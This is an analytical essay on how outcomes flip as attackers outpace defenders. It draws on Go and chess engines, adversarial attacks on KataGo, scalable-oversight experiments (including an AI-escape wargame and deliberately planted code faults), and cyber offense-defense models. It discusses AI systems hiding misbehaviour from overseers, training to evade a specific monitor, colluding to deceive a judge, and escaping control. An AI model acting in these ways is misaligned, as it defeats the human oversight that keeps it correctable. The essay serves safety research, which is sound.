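Go programs went through the same change in months. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo*). A later version beat the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

Google DeepMind (2017) published approximate ratings for each version. Ratings for the human players are harder to find. A 2017 forum post, *New version of AlphaGo trained only by playing itself beats existing AlphaGo*, puts Lee at around 3500 and Ke at around 3660. With Lee's figure as the fixed defence, the Elo formula gives:

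| Version | Date of its best-known match | Approximate rating | Expected score against Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3100 | 9% |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3700 | 76% |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4800 | 99.9% |

If the ratings rose steadily between these dates, the expected score went from 10% to 90% in about seven months. The actual score against Lee was 80%, close to the predicted 76%, although five games are a weak test. Even if games between programs exaggerate the rating gaps by a factor of two, the rise took little more than a year.

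A given lead in Elo points means the same odds in chess and Go, so on that scale outcomes depended no more steeply on relative strength in Go than in chess. AlphaGo improved much faster than chess engines did, gaining about 1,100 points a year compared with their 58.

AlphaGo's designers had found a better method. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo searches through possible moves and uses deep neural networks to evaluate positions and choose moves. DeepMind also had a large team and far more computing power than earlier Go projects. Crazy Stone, an older program, is rated about 1900 on DeepMind's chart, but some of the gap between it and AlphaGo reflects how much each project could spend. Chess engines overtook human players through decades of faster chips and better software, without a comparable burst of investment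 combined with a new method.

Go programs also improved slowly for a long time before their rapid final gains. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that they took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, compared with about 49 in chess. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by only one year. The trend predicted the date well, but a professional player could not have used it to predict that the reversal, once it began, would be over within a year.

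Large gains can take much less than seven months within a single training run. AlphaGo Zero, the next version, started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. According to the forum post, after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Someone who judged progress by public matches would have missed the steps in between.

### How much material skill can replace

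In a contest between an AI system and humanity, people start with most of the world's resources, so a game that starts with equal forces is a poor model. Chess odds games, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, are a closer match.

Engines have become much better at odds games, in which they start with a handicap. In 2008, the engine Rybka narrowly lost to Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world, in games where it gave up a pawn or a little more. In 2020, grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight. Volunteers then adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) for odds games. At first they only changed a setting called contempt, which makes an engine avoid easy draws and simple positions. They later trained separate neural networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger, according to a post in the forum thread *One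 million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

Recent results depend heavily on how long the human has to think:

| Leela gives up | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, world no. 2, May 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Rook | Players in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly the same | 44½ of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 (71%) |
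| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 of 34 (41%) |

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported Nakamura's defeat, though his result was better than other elite players had achieved. According to a post in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), members of the world top 50 had scored 4% without a win in 80 earlier games against the same version. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists Xiong as the only entrant to beat the engine overall in the queen-for-knight challenge, which several other grandmasters also entered.

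In slow games the engine can concede much less. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would break even with an extra rook, and that a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight. The best players, rated around 2800, should therefore win slow games with an extra knight. These estimates rest on few games, only two of them at knight odds.

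The project puts the difference between three-minute and 90-minute chess at about 600 Elo points for strong players with an extra rook. That is three times the gap between the two break-even ratings, so the added thinking time helps the human more than having an extra rook instead of an extra knight. In an earlier match, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), grandmaster Awonder Liang played with an extra knight and won one game, drew seven and lost six, with all six losses in the ten fastest games. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player more because that player starts with a winning position and mainly needs to avoid mistakes.

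The break-even estimates imply that an extra knight is worth roughly 1,000 rating points. An ordinary version of Leela was rated 3586 on the final Swedish list, almost 1,000 points above the grandmaster who would break even with an extra knight. A lead of that size gives the stronger player odds of nearly 300 to one when both sides start with the same pieces. Engines improved by 58 points a year, so they took about 17 years to gain that much. The calculation mixes ratings from games between engines with ratings from games between people, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

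A moderate advantage in resources can offset a very large advantage in skill if the defender has time to think. But the defender also has to play very accurately. In the Jerusalem games, every player who beat Leela with an extra rook scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy, and some players who scored over 90% lost.

Applying this exchange rate outside chess would be a mistake. By the textbook values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a side missing a rook still has 87% of its opponent's material, and one missing its queen has 77%. An AI system that began with a few rented computers would have a tiny fraction of humanity's resources, and chess results don't show whether any amount of skill could make up for that. But an AI system might earn money, steal computing power or persuade people to help it, whereas chess pieces cannot change sides.

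Other features of board games also limit the comparison, and they do not all favour the same side. Both players see the whole board, so neither can hide an attack or a defence. Hidden information in real contests adds luck, which would tend to make outcomes depend less steeply on relative strength. The rules of board games are also fixed, so Kasparov could not switch Deep Blue off, add pieces to his own side or refuse to let it move, whereas people who run an AI system can restrict what it does.

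Chess also forbids outside help, and the engine's success when it gives odds depends on human error. In the thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), one commenter suggests that Leela's approach works very well against people but probably less well against other engines. A grandmaster with an extra rook and a strong engine to consult would almost certainly win. Human defenders with trusted AI assistance are more like that grandmaster than like one playing alone, if the assistance is good enough.

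### When weaker programs beat stronger ones

All of these calculations assume that a player's strength is one number. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position but not the network's internal values.

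The first attacking program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the program took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the same program lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the protected version, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new program exploited a different weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and fails to save them from capture. The program won 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In most lost games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning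 at above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured, often until one move before.

The attacking program is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it, but people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Knowing one thing about the opponent made up for having both less skill and less material, whereas in the odds games it took great general skill to make up for missing material.

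KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacking program lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the new version, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. These changes in win rate had little to do with general playing strength.

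Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to close the gap, with three defences:

- More training on ring positions. A new attacking program still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, at a very high level of search.
- Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a newly trained one won 81% of games after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. That attacker won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much.
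- A different type of neural network. It lost 78% of games to an attacking program adjusted to it.

Tseng and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the balance favours attackers, but the evidence on computing power is more mixed. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. The attacker's advantage came largely from moving last, since each test pitted a new attack against a defender that could no longer adapt. A defender that kept learning during the contest might do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this.

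Amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Such relationships, as in rock-paper-scissors, are called non-transitive. This cycle is real and extreme, unlike the mild one among Seven's imaginary chess players. Wang and colleagues note earlier research arguing that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would have made such a cycle unlikely at KataGo's level.

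No set of Elo ratings can describe a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Suppose that each of the three wins 97% of its games against the opponent it usually beats, and that all pairs play equally often. The best-fitting ratings are then identical and predict a 50% score in every pairing. Leaving out the games between KataGo and the attacking program makes the forecast worse, because the ratings would then put KataGo far above the amateurs and the amateurs far above the attacking program. They would predict an almost certain win for KataGo against the attacking program, to which it nearly always loses.

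A forecast based on general capability can therefore be wrong in either direction. An AI system far more capable than its overseers might still fall for a trap they found by testing a copy of it, and an AI monitor that outperforms people on average might miss an attack that a much weaker system learned by practising against that monitor. Such practice requires access to the monitor, and an attack learned against one system may work poorly against others. Without retraining, the program that beat KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Keeping monitors private therefore gives defenders some protection, but people who understood the ring trick also used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs.

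## Experiments in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones

An AI system acting against human wishes would probably try to hide this from whoever checked its work, unlike chess and Go programs, whose moves are visible to their opponents. Research on this problem, called scalable oversight, looks for methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Most experiments test whether one such method works, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the overseer's chance of success changes as either side becomes more capable. Their results come closest to directly measuring how steeply outcomes depend on the relative strength of AI systems and their overseers.

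In each game, one AI model, the overseer or defender, tries to stop another, the attacker, from getting past it. The researchers varied which model played which role. Because all the overseers were AI models, the results apply more directly to trusted AI overseers than to human ones.

### Two ratings and the line between them

Each model has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It also has two ratings for each game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen system. The researchers calculated the game ratings by matching the models against one another and finding the ratings that best fit the win counts under the Elo formula. A lead in game rating therefore gives the odds of winning that game, whereas a 400-point lead in general rating means only that people would prefer the model's answers about ten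 times in eleven.

Engels and colleagues propose that as a model's general rating increases, its game rating is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. Below some minimum general rating, a slightly better model does no better at the game, just as a toddler who cannot make legal chess moves loses every time. Above the minimum, each additional point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the game rating, and that number is the slope. Once a model plays as well as the game allows, more general ability makes no difference.

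In one experiment, AI models wrote programs that played a counting game against one another. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. As predicted, ratings in the game were flat among the weakest models, which often broke the rules, then rose roughly in a straight line, then levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy. Among these top models, ratings were higher for playing first than for playing second, as expected in a game the first player can always win. A few models did not fit the pattern, perhaps because general ability was measured by Chatbot Arena scores, which also reflect how much people like a model's answers.

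### Mafia and Debate

In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and one player, the Mafia, secretly works against them. Each night the Mafia removes a villager. Each day the surviving players talk for three rounds, speaking once per round in random order, and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins if only one villager is left.

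Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' ratings rose faster, so greater capability helped models more at catching a liar than at lying. The researchers warn that the slopes might differ in other versions of the game, such as those with several Mafia players who could collude or villagers of mixed ability.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer judges who wins. The debaters can see everything said so far. The judge reads their arguments but not the article that contains the answer. This setup imitates a person overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do. The questions came from four collections, with 20 from each.

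On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but debaters' ratings barely changed with their capability. Results were similar for questions about long texts and for logic puzzles, though the puzzle data were noisier. On a set of yes-or-no questions, general capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

The flat rating for debaters is encouraging, but a more capable liar may still be more persuasive. Each judge heard two debaters of matching ability, so a better liar also faced a better opponent. Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

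### From slopes to steepness

Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning takes 763 game points. If the overseer stays the same, the overseen system gains those points at a rate set by its own slope, so

general points from 10% to 90% = 763 / (overseen system's slope)

A slope of 2 gives about 380 general points, a slope of 1 gives 763, and a slope of 0.5 gives about 1,530. If the slope is zero, the odds stay the same however capable the overseen system becomes. The odds also stop changing if that system reaches the game's ceiling first.

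If both sides gain general ability at the same rate, we divide by the overseen system's slope minus the overseer's. A negative result means that the odds are shifting towards the overseer. For example, if the slopes are 1.2 for the overseer and 0.8 for the overseen system, the odds shift towards the overseer when both improve equally, and stay level when the overseer improves two thirds as fast as the overseen system.

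The study also included a code task, in which the overseer looks for a fault that the other model deliberately put in a program, and a wargame about an AI system trying to escape from an imaginary company. The fitted slopes differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Overseer's slope | Overseen system's slope | Who gains if both improve equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Positive, and the steeper of the two | Positive | Overseer |
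| Debate | Positive | About zero | Overseer |
| Wargame | Positive | About zero | Overseer |
| Code | Nearly zero | Steep | Overseen system |

Against a fixed defence, only the overseen system's slope matters. Among the models tested, smooth growth in the overseen system's general ability would therefore not have reversed the odds in Debate or the wargame. The code task best fits the argument for a sudden reversal, because the overseen systems improved quickly while more capable overseers performed hardly any better than weaker ones.

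Even in the code task, the overseers had a large advantage, and the most capable overseen models barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. These models did better than less capable ones because they produced more faults that met the task's rules. A given overseer did not miss a larger share of these faults when the model that wrote them had greater general ability. The overseers' ratings may also be too high, because the rules do not penalize false alarms, so an overseer that rejected every program would never lose.

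### Oversight in stages

Several AI developers hope to oversee much stronger AI systems in stages. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system that checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding stages makes the gap in ability at each stage smaller, but every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage.

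The formula is simple if both slopes are 1. Let G be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, B the overseer's lead in game rating when both sides have equal general ability, and n the number of equal stages. Then

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − B)/400))]^n

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's lead at equal ability | 1 stage | 2 stages | 4 stages | 10 stages |
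|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% | less than 0.1% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

If the game favours neither side at equal ability, extra stages of oversight only add chances to fail. Extra stages help, up to a point, if the game favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues show that in games strongly tilted towards the overseer, the best number of stages approaches one for every 174 points of the gap in ability.

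Stages can also make the reversal much more gradual. With a single stage, the overseer's chance of success falls from 90% to 10% as the gap widens by 763 points, regardless of its lead at equal ability. With the best number of stages, the same fall takes about 1,660 points if that lead is 400 points, and about 14,000 if it is 800. With a chain of overseers, a defender's advantage can therefore slow the reversal as well as delay it. The chain requires systems at every intermediate level of ability, and each system that passes its check must be trustworthy enough to carry out the next one, because a system that wrongly passed would oversee the next stage.

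The researchers combined the fitted lines with the best number of stages to calculate the overseer's chance of success across a 400-point gap. It was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code task and 9.4% in the wargame. The chance was lowest in the wargame even though its slopes favour the overseer, because slopes determine how the odds change, not their starting level, and escape rates were high overall. Extra stages do not help when weaker systems escape as easily as stronger ones, because the first stage is then as hard as the last.

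The 51.7% result for Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge guessing at random would pick the right side half the time.

Guessing would also work well in Mafia. If the game opens with a night and the villagers draw lots to choose whom to remove, they have a 1 in 5 chance of removing the Mafia on the first day and, if they fail, a 1 in 3 chance on the second, or 47% overall. This is more than three times the calculated 13.5%, so badly outmatched villagers would do better to ignore the discussion and guess. The Elo formula allows an overseer's chance of winning to fall almost to zero, so it will exaggerate how far the odds can turn against the overseer in any task where guessing often succeeds.

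### How much the slopes can support

The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the widest gap in the study was 274 points, between models with general ratings of 1103 and 1377. At a slope of 1, the rise from 10% to 90% would cover nearly three times that range, and the line might bend or level off beyond the observed gaps.

The slopes within the range are also uncertain. A judge who got 14 of a collection's 20 questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Combining many pairs of models reduces this error only partly, because every pair faced the same few questions. Chatbot Arena ratings are also a noisy measure of ability, because they come from votes for the more likeable answer. Random error in general ratings makes fitted slopes shallower than the true ones, much as unmeasured troop quality did in the battle data.

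The overseen models were also instructed to play a part and had not been trained to win these games, whereas the program that beat KataGo at Go had trained against that one opponent. A system trained for long enough to get past a particular overseer could have a much steeper slope than one that was only told to try. Its results might also be non-transitive, like those in Go.

The wargame is the weakest evidence of the four. Another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated every game and decided whether the escape had succeeded. It put the same fictional scientist in about 12% of the games, which suggests that its narrative habits influenced events. Telling it to be strict did not noticeably change the results. Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and that the high escape rates do not support conclusions about real systems.

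The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, with models no stronger than that spring's version of GPT-4o. Those models are now far behind the best, and some may have been near the bottom of the three-part line, where a model is only starting to play competently. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* offers some support for this. It reports that GPT-5-mini, a later model, seemed to understand the rules of games similar to Mafia but missed very simple inferences. As with the Connect Four programs, the steepness found among weak players may not hold for strong ones.

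### Other tests of weaker judges

In most newer experiments, a weaker judge can usefully assess stronger models, and debate makes this easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. It pairs small judges with stronger debaters on code and logic problems. In one pairing, the debater could solve 65% of the code problems alone and the judge 52%, so the debater's odds of solving a problem were about 1.7 times the judge's. Success across this modest gap is weak evidence that oversight would work across much larger ones.

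A better debate format can make up for some of a judge's weakness, so a defender can become stronger even if its general ability is fixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts as the reward for training a stronger model. It compared a single statement, a statement followed by an opponent's reply, and a version with a final rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, each added turn improved accuracy. The weakened judge with the rebuttal was almost as accurate as the standard judge without it, while the standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in early tests.

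There is also some evidence for a minimum level of judge ability. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) had seven judges each run a tournament between the same four debaters. Six judges of varying ability ranked the debaters identically. The weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could not tell them apart, as the three-part line predicts for a judge below the minimum. But the tournaments measured which model argued better, and a judge can be good at recognizing better arguments without being good at finding the truth.

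The studies agree less about whether the debaters' ability matters. Engels and colleagues found almost no effect, but they cite 2024 studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues in which stronger debaters could make judges more accurate. If so, the overseen system's slope would be negative, and progress in AI would help the overseer even if the overseer itself did not improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. With a single adviser, GPT-4o did better when the adviser was stronger and worse when it was weaker, and a confidently wrong adviser sharply reduced its accuracy. Weak advisers swayed the smaller judge as easily as strong ones did. Debate made both judges more robust, but GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on which debater spoke first and how strong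 the debaters were.

None of these experiments varies both sides' ability widely enough to give a second estimate of steepness, and most of them concern debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods, and proposes a common measure for comparing methods. The contrast between Debate and the code task is a good reason to take this warning seriously.

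Some AI overseers used in practice are about as capable as the systems they check. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every proposed change to its internal code. The reviewer and the model that writes code are both part of Codex, so there is little or no gap in general ability. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, but this mostly reflects how well the reviewer finds accidental mistakes, which may be easier to catch than deliberate ones. Reviews were much better when the reviewer could see the whole codebase instead of only the proposed change. If general ability adds as little to code review as Engels and colleagues found, giving overseers more information may strengthen them more than replacing them with better models.

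## Models in which the defence also grows

Tools such as AI code reviewers let defenders benefit from the same progress as attackers. In the ratio form, the odds stay constant if both sides grow at the same rate. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, presents models of invasions and cyberattacks in which equal growth instead favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

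Their contest success function gives the attacker's expected success, such as the size of the force that crosses a border, instead of only its chance of winning. They use it to define two measures of the balance between offence and defence:

- **Ratio-for-success** is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that brings the attacker a chosen level of success. If overcoming a $1 million defence takes $3 million, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio means an easier attack.
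- **Success-from-a-ratio** is the attacker's expected success when the two investments stand in a chosen ratio, for example when they are equal.

Earlier scholars often gave the balance as a single number, such as 3:1. This assumes that if $3 million overcomes $1 million, then $6 million overcomes $2 million. The ratio form rests on the same assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe let both measures vary with the level of investment.

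### Gaps and saturation

In the invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly along a front. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, but only a limited number of soldiers can usefully fight at each. Defenders also have a local advantage, so breaking through at a point takes more attackers than there are defenders there.

Suppose that the front has ten points, that at most one unit of force fits at each point, and that breaking through uses up two attackers per defender. The defender spreads its force evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it faces a tenth of a unit, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With three units each, the attacker breaks through at three points and gets 1.2 through in total. With five units each, half a unit defends every point, and nothing gets through.

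The software model concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D at random, then

expected zero days = A × (N − D) / N

In a program with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. The attacker has to find two flaws to expect one zero day when the defender has found five, and all ten when the defender has found nine.

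In both models, while investment is low, more of it helps the attacker exploit gaps that the defender has left. Once the defender can cover nearly every point or find nearly every flaw, few gaps remain.

Missile defence probably never reaches saturation, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would interfere with one another. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors score two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred score twenty. Growth on both sides then always favours the attacker. Similarly, an AI monitor that independently misses 1% of harmful actions would miss an average of one in 100 attempts and 100 in 10,000, even if monitoring kept pace with the attempts.

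### A program with 20 flaws

An invented example shows how much the assumption of a fixed defence matters. A program has 20 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, all independently. A given flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender does not, which has probability a(1 − d). The attacker's chance of holding at least one usable flaw is therefore

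1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^20

| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Chance of a usable flaw if the defender improves equally | Chance of a usable flaw if the defender stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% |
| 10% | 85% | 64% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 18% | over 99.9% |

The attacker ends up almost certain to succeed if the defence stays fixed, but if both sides improve equally, its chance of success rises to near certainty and then falls back to where it started.

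Equal improvement by the defender barely slows the initial rise, though. With a fixed defence, the attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw goes from 10% to 90% as a rises about 21-fold. If the defender improves equally, a has to rise about 24-fold. If a doubled every six months, this would take about 26 months against a fixed defence and 27 against an improving one. The difference is small because a defender who finds few flaws will rarely find the ones the attacker has found.

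The defender also recovers late, because the attacker has a better than even chance whenever both sides find between about 3.5% and 96.5% of the flaws. Defenders who doubled their skill and saw no benefit might conclude that the effort was useless, when they had not yet done enough.

### How far the assumptions matter

The recovery depends on the defender fixing the flaws it finds. If both sides find 99% of flaws, but the defender fixes only 90% of those it finds before an attacker can use them, the attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw is 90% instead of 18%. Better discovery cannot make up for this, because even a defender who found every flaw would leave a tenth of them open.

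The outcome also depends on how many flaws the software has. In the example, a program with 200 flaws instead of 20 would give the attacker an 86% chance when both sides find 99% of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect very efficient tools to favour defenders decisively only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies their ideas to organisations with outdated defences, cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably produce more, and more complex, products to defend. Lohn adds that AI may also help people design less vulnerable systems.

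The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is the one most likely to be too pessimistic for the defender. Security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching achieves little because attackers have rarely found the flaws that defenders find. But automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap helps the defender. Evidence that AI models share many of the same mistakes makes overlap more plausible, though that evidence comes from other tasks.

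Overlap could also make the outcome depend much more steeply on relative strength. In the extreme case, both sides find flaws in the same order, starting with the easiest. If the defender has found and fixed ten, an attacker has no way in until it finds an eleventh. The smooth curve of the 20-flaw example then becomes a step, because the outcome depends only on which side has found more flaws.

The two sides also may not improve equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It notes that AI tools are hard to adopt where reliability is essential because there are no standard ways to check their quality, a constraint that attackers do not face.

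### When repairs take time and new flaws appear

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies the defence of AI systems against inputs that get past their safeguards. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender eventually blocks every attack on a finite list if each round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. If that minimum is 10%, their formula guarantees at least a 95% chance of blocking a list of 20 attacks within 60 rounds, and a list of 2,000 within 106. A much longer list therefore needs only moderately more time, provided that its attacks are just as easy to find.

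If the list of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because a model accepts longer and longer inputs, the defender still blocks each attack eventually but may never have all of them blocked at the same time. An attacker who keeps searching needs only one unblocked attack. The condition that updates preserve earlier repairs is also hard to meet for AI systems, because further training can weaken existing safeguards.

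Queueing models account for delays by describing how work piles up when it arrives faster than people can handle it. In an example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), flaws arrive four times faster, and attack and defence also become four times faster. The typical number of open flaws stays the same because every part of the process speeds up equally. If only the attacker uses AI, the expected number rises substantially.

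Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a less reassuring result by letting attackers attract one another. Each attacker working on a flaw draws in others, exploits the flaw once and leaves, so the number of attackers can grow exponentially until the defender fixes it. The defender first has to discover the flaw and then work through a queue of repairs. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both of these:

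- the rate at which the defender discovers flaws;
- the net repair rate, which is how many flaws the defender can repair per month minus how many new ones appear.

This is a true threshold. For example, if the defender's two rates, the rate at which attackers arrive independently, and the rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw are all one per month, the formula gives an average of 8 exploits per flaw when the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.5 per month, 120 at a rate of 0.9, and no finite average at 1. Extra discovery cannot make up for slow repair, or the reverse. If the defender has a fixed total capacity to divide between the two, it does best by making the discovery rate equal to the net repair rate.

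Cosandal and colleagues also give an example in which AI multiplies offensive and defensive capabilities by the same factor and still pushes the system over the threshold. Under the formula, this could happen in at least one way. Suppose each attacker draws in others at a rate of 2 per month and leaves at a rate of 1.5, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.5, while the defender discovers flaws at a rate of 1. If AI doubles recruitment and discovery but not the rate of leaving, the attackers' growth rate rises to 2.5 and the defender's discovery rate rises only to 2.

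Crossing the threshold makes the average infinite but may change little for a typical flaw, because the infinite average comes from rare flaws that stay open for an unusually long time. An infinite average also requires a potentially unlimited supply of attackers. In a second version of the model, where attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, the average is always finite.

### When attackers wear down the defence

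AI can also help attackers evade particular defences. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this effect to a contest success function of the kind Tullock introduced. In a simplified notation, the attacker's odds are

baseline odds × h / (1 + E)

Here h is the factor by which AI multiplies an attack's power, and E is the effect of the defender's AI, which the attacker's AI can reduce. With baseline odds of 1 to 9 and an E of 9, the attacker has about a 1% chance. If its AI triples h and leaves E unchanged, the chance rises to 3%. If the AI also cuts E to 3, the chance rises to nearly 8%. Evasion, the reduction of E, therefore makes outcomes respond more steeply to the attacker's progress when the defence is fixed.

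Bono then lets both sides choose how much to invest. As long as the defender finds some investment worthwhile and responds optimally, the chance of a breach is proportional to the square root of the attacker's leverage. Leverage is the power of the attack divided by how much each unit of defensive investment still achieves. Raising the chance of a breach from 1% to 10% then takes a hundredfold increase in leverage, compared with about elevenfold against a strong but fixed defence. Going from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in both cases, so a defender who keeps responding gains a lot of time while breaches are rare but does not slow this later reversal.

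There is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that each additional unit of attacker AI does not erode the defence too quickly. If erosion is exponential, there may be several equilibria, and a small change could move the contest from one to another. Bono excludes that case, so the main model is smooth partly by assumption.

The model has a threshold in the number of systems a defender must protect, such as email and cloud accounts. Above it, an extra unit of attacker investment matters more than an extra unit of defence, though the attacker is not necessarily the likely winner. Suppose that defence is initially 20 times as effective per unit as attack on a single system, but that the defender must divide its capacity to analyse warning signs equally among all its systems. The attacker's investment then becomes more effective than the defender's above 20 systems. Sharing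 information between systems can remove the threshold. If each system also benefits from a tenth of the analysis done on every other system, the defender's investment stays at least twice as effective as the attacker's, however many systems there are.

An extension of the model also has a level of sharing above which complex attacks across several systems are no longer worthwhile, so attackers switch to simpler ones. The chance of a breach drops abruptly at that level, but only by the extra cost of a complex attack divided by the value of the prize. If the extra cost is 5% of the prize's value, the chance falls by five percentage points.

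### Tipping points and lags

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model an arms race with feedback. Prevention removes dangerous options, for example by revoking an AI agent's access to payments, which makes attack capability less worth developing. Attack capability in turn opens up new dangerous options and so wears prevention down. With C for the attacker's capability and P for accumulated prevention, their illustrative numbers give

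growth rate of C = 0.5 × exp(−P) − 0.1

change in P per period = 0.3 − 0.5 × C

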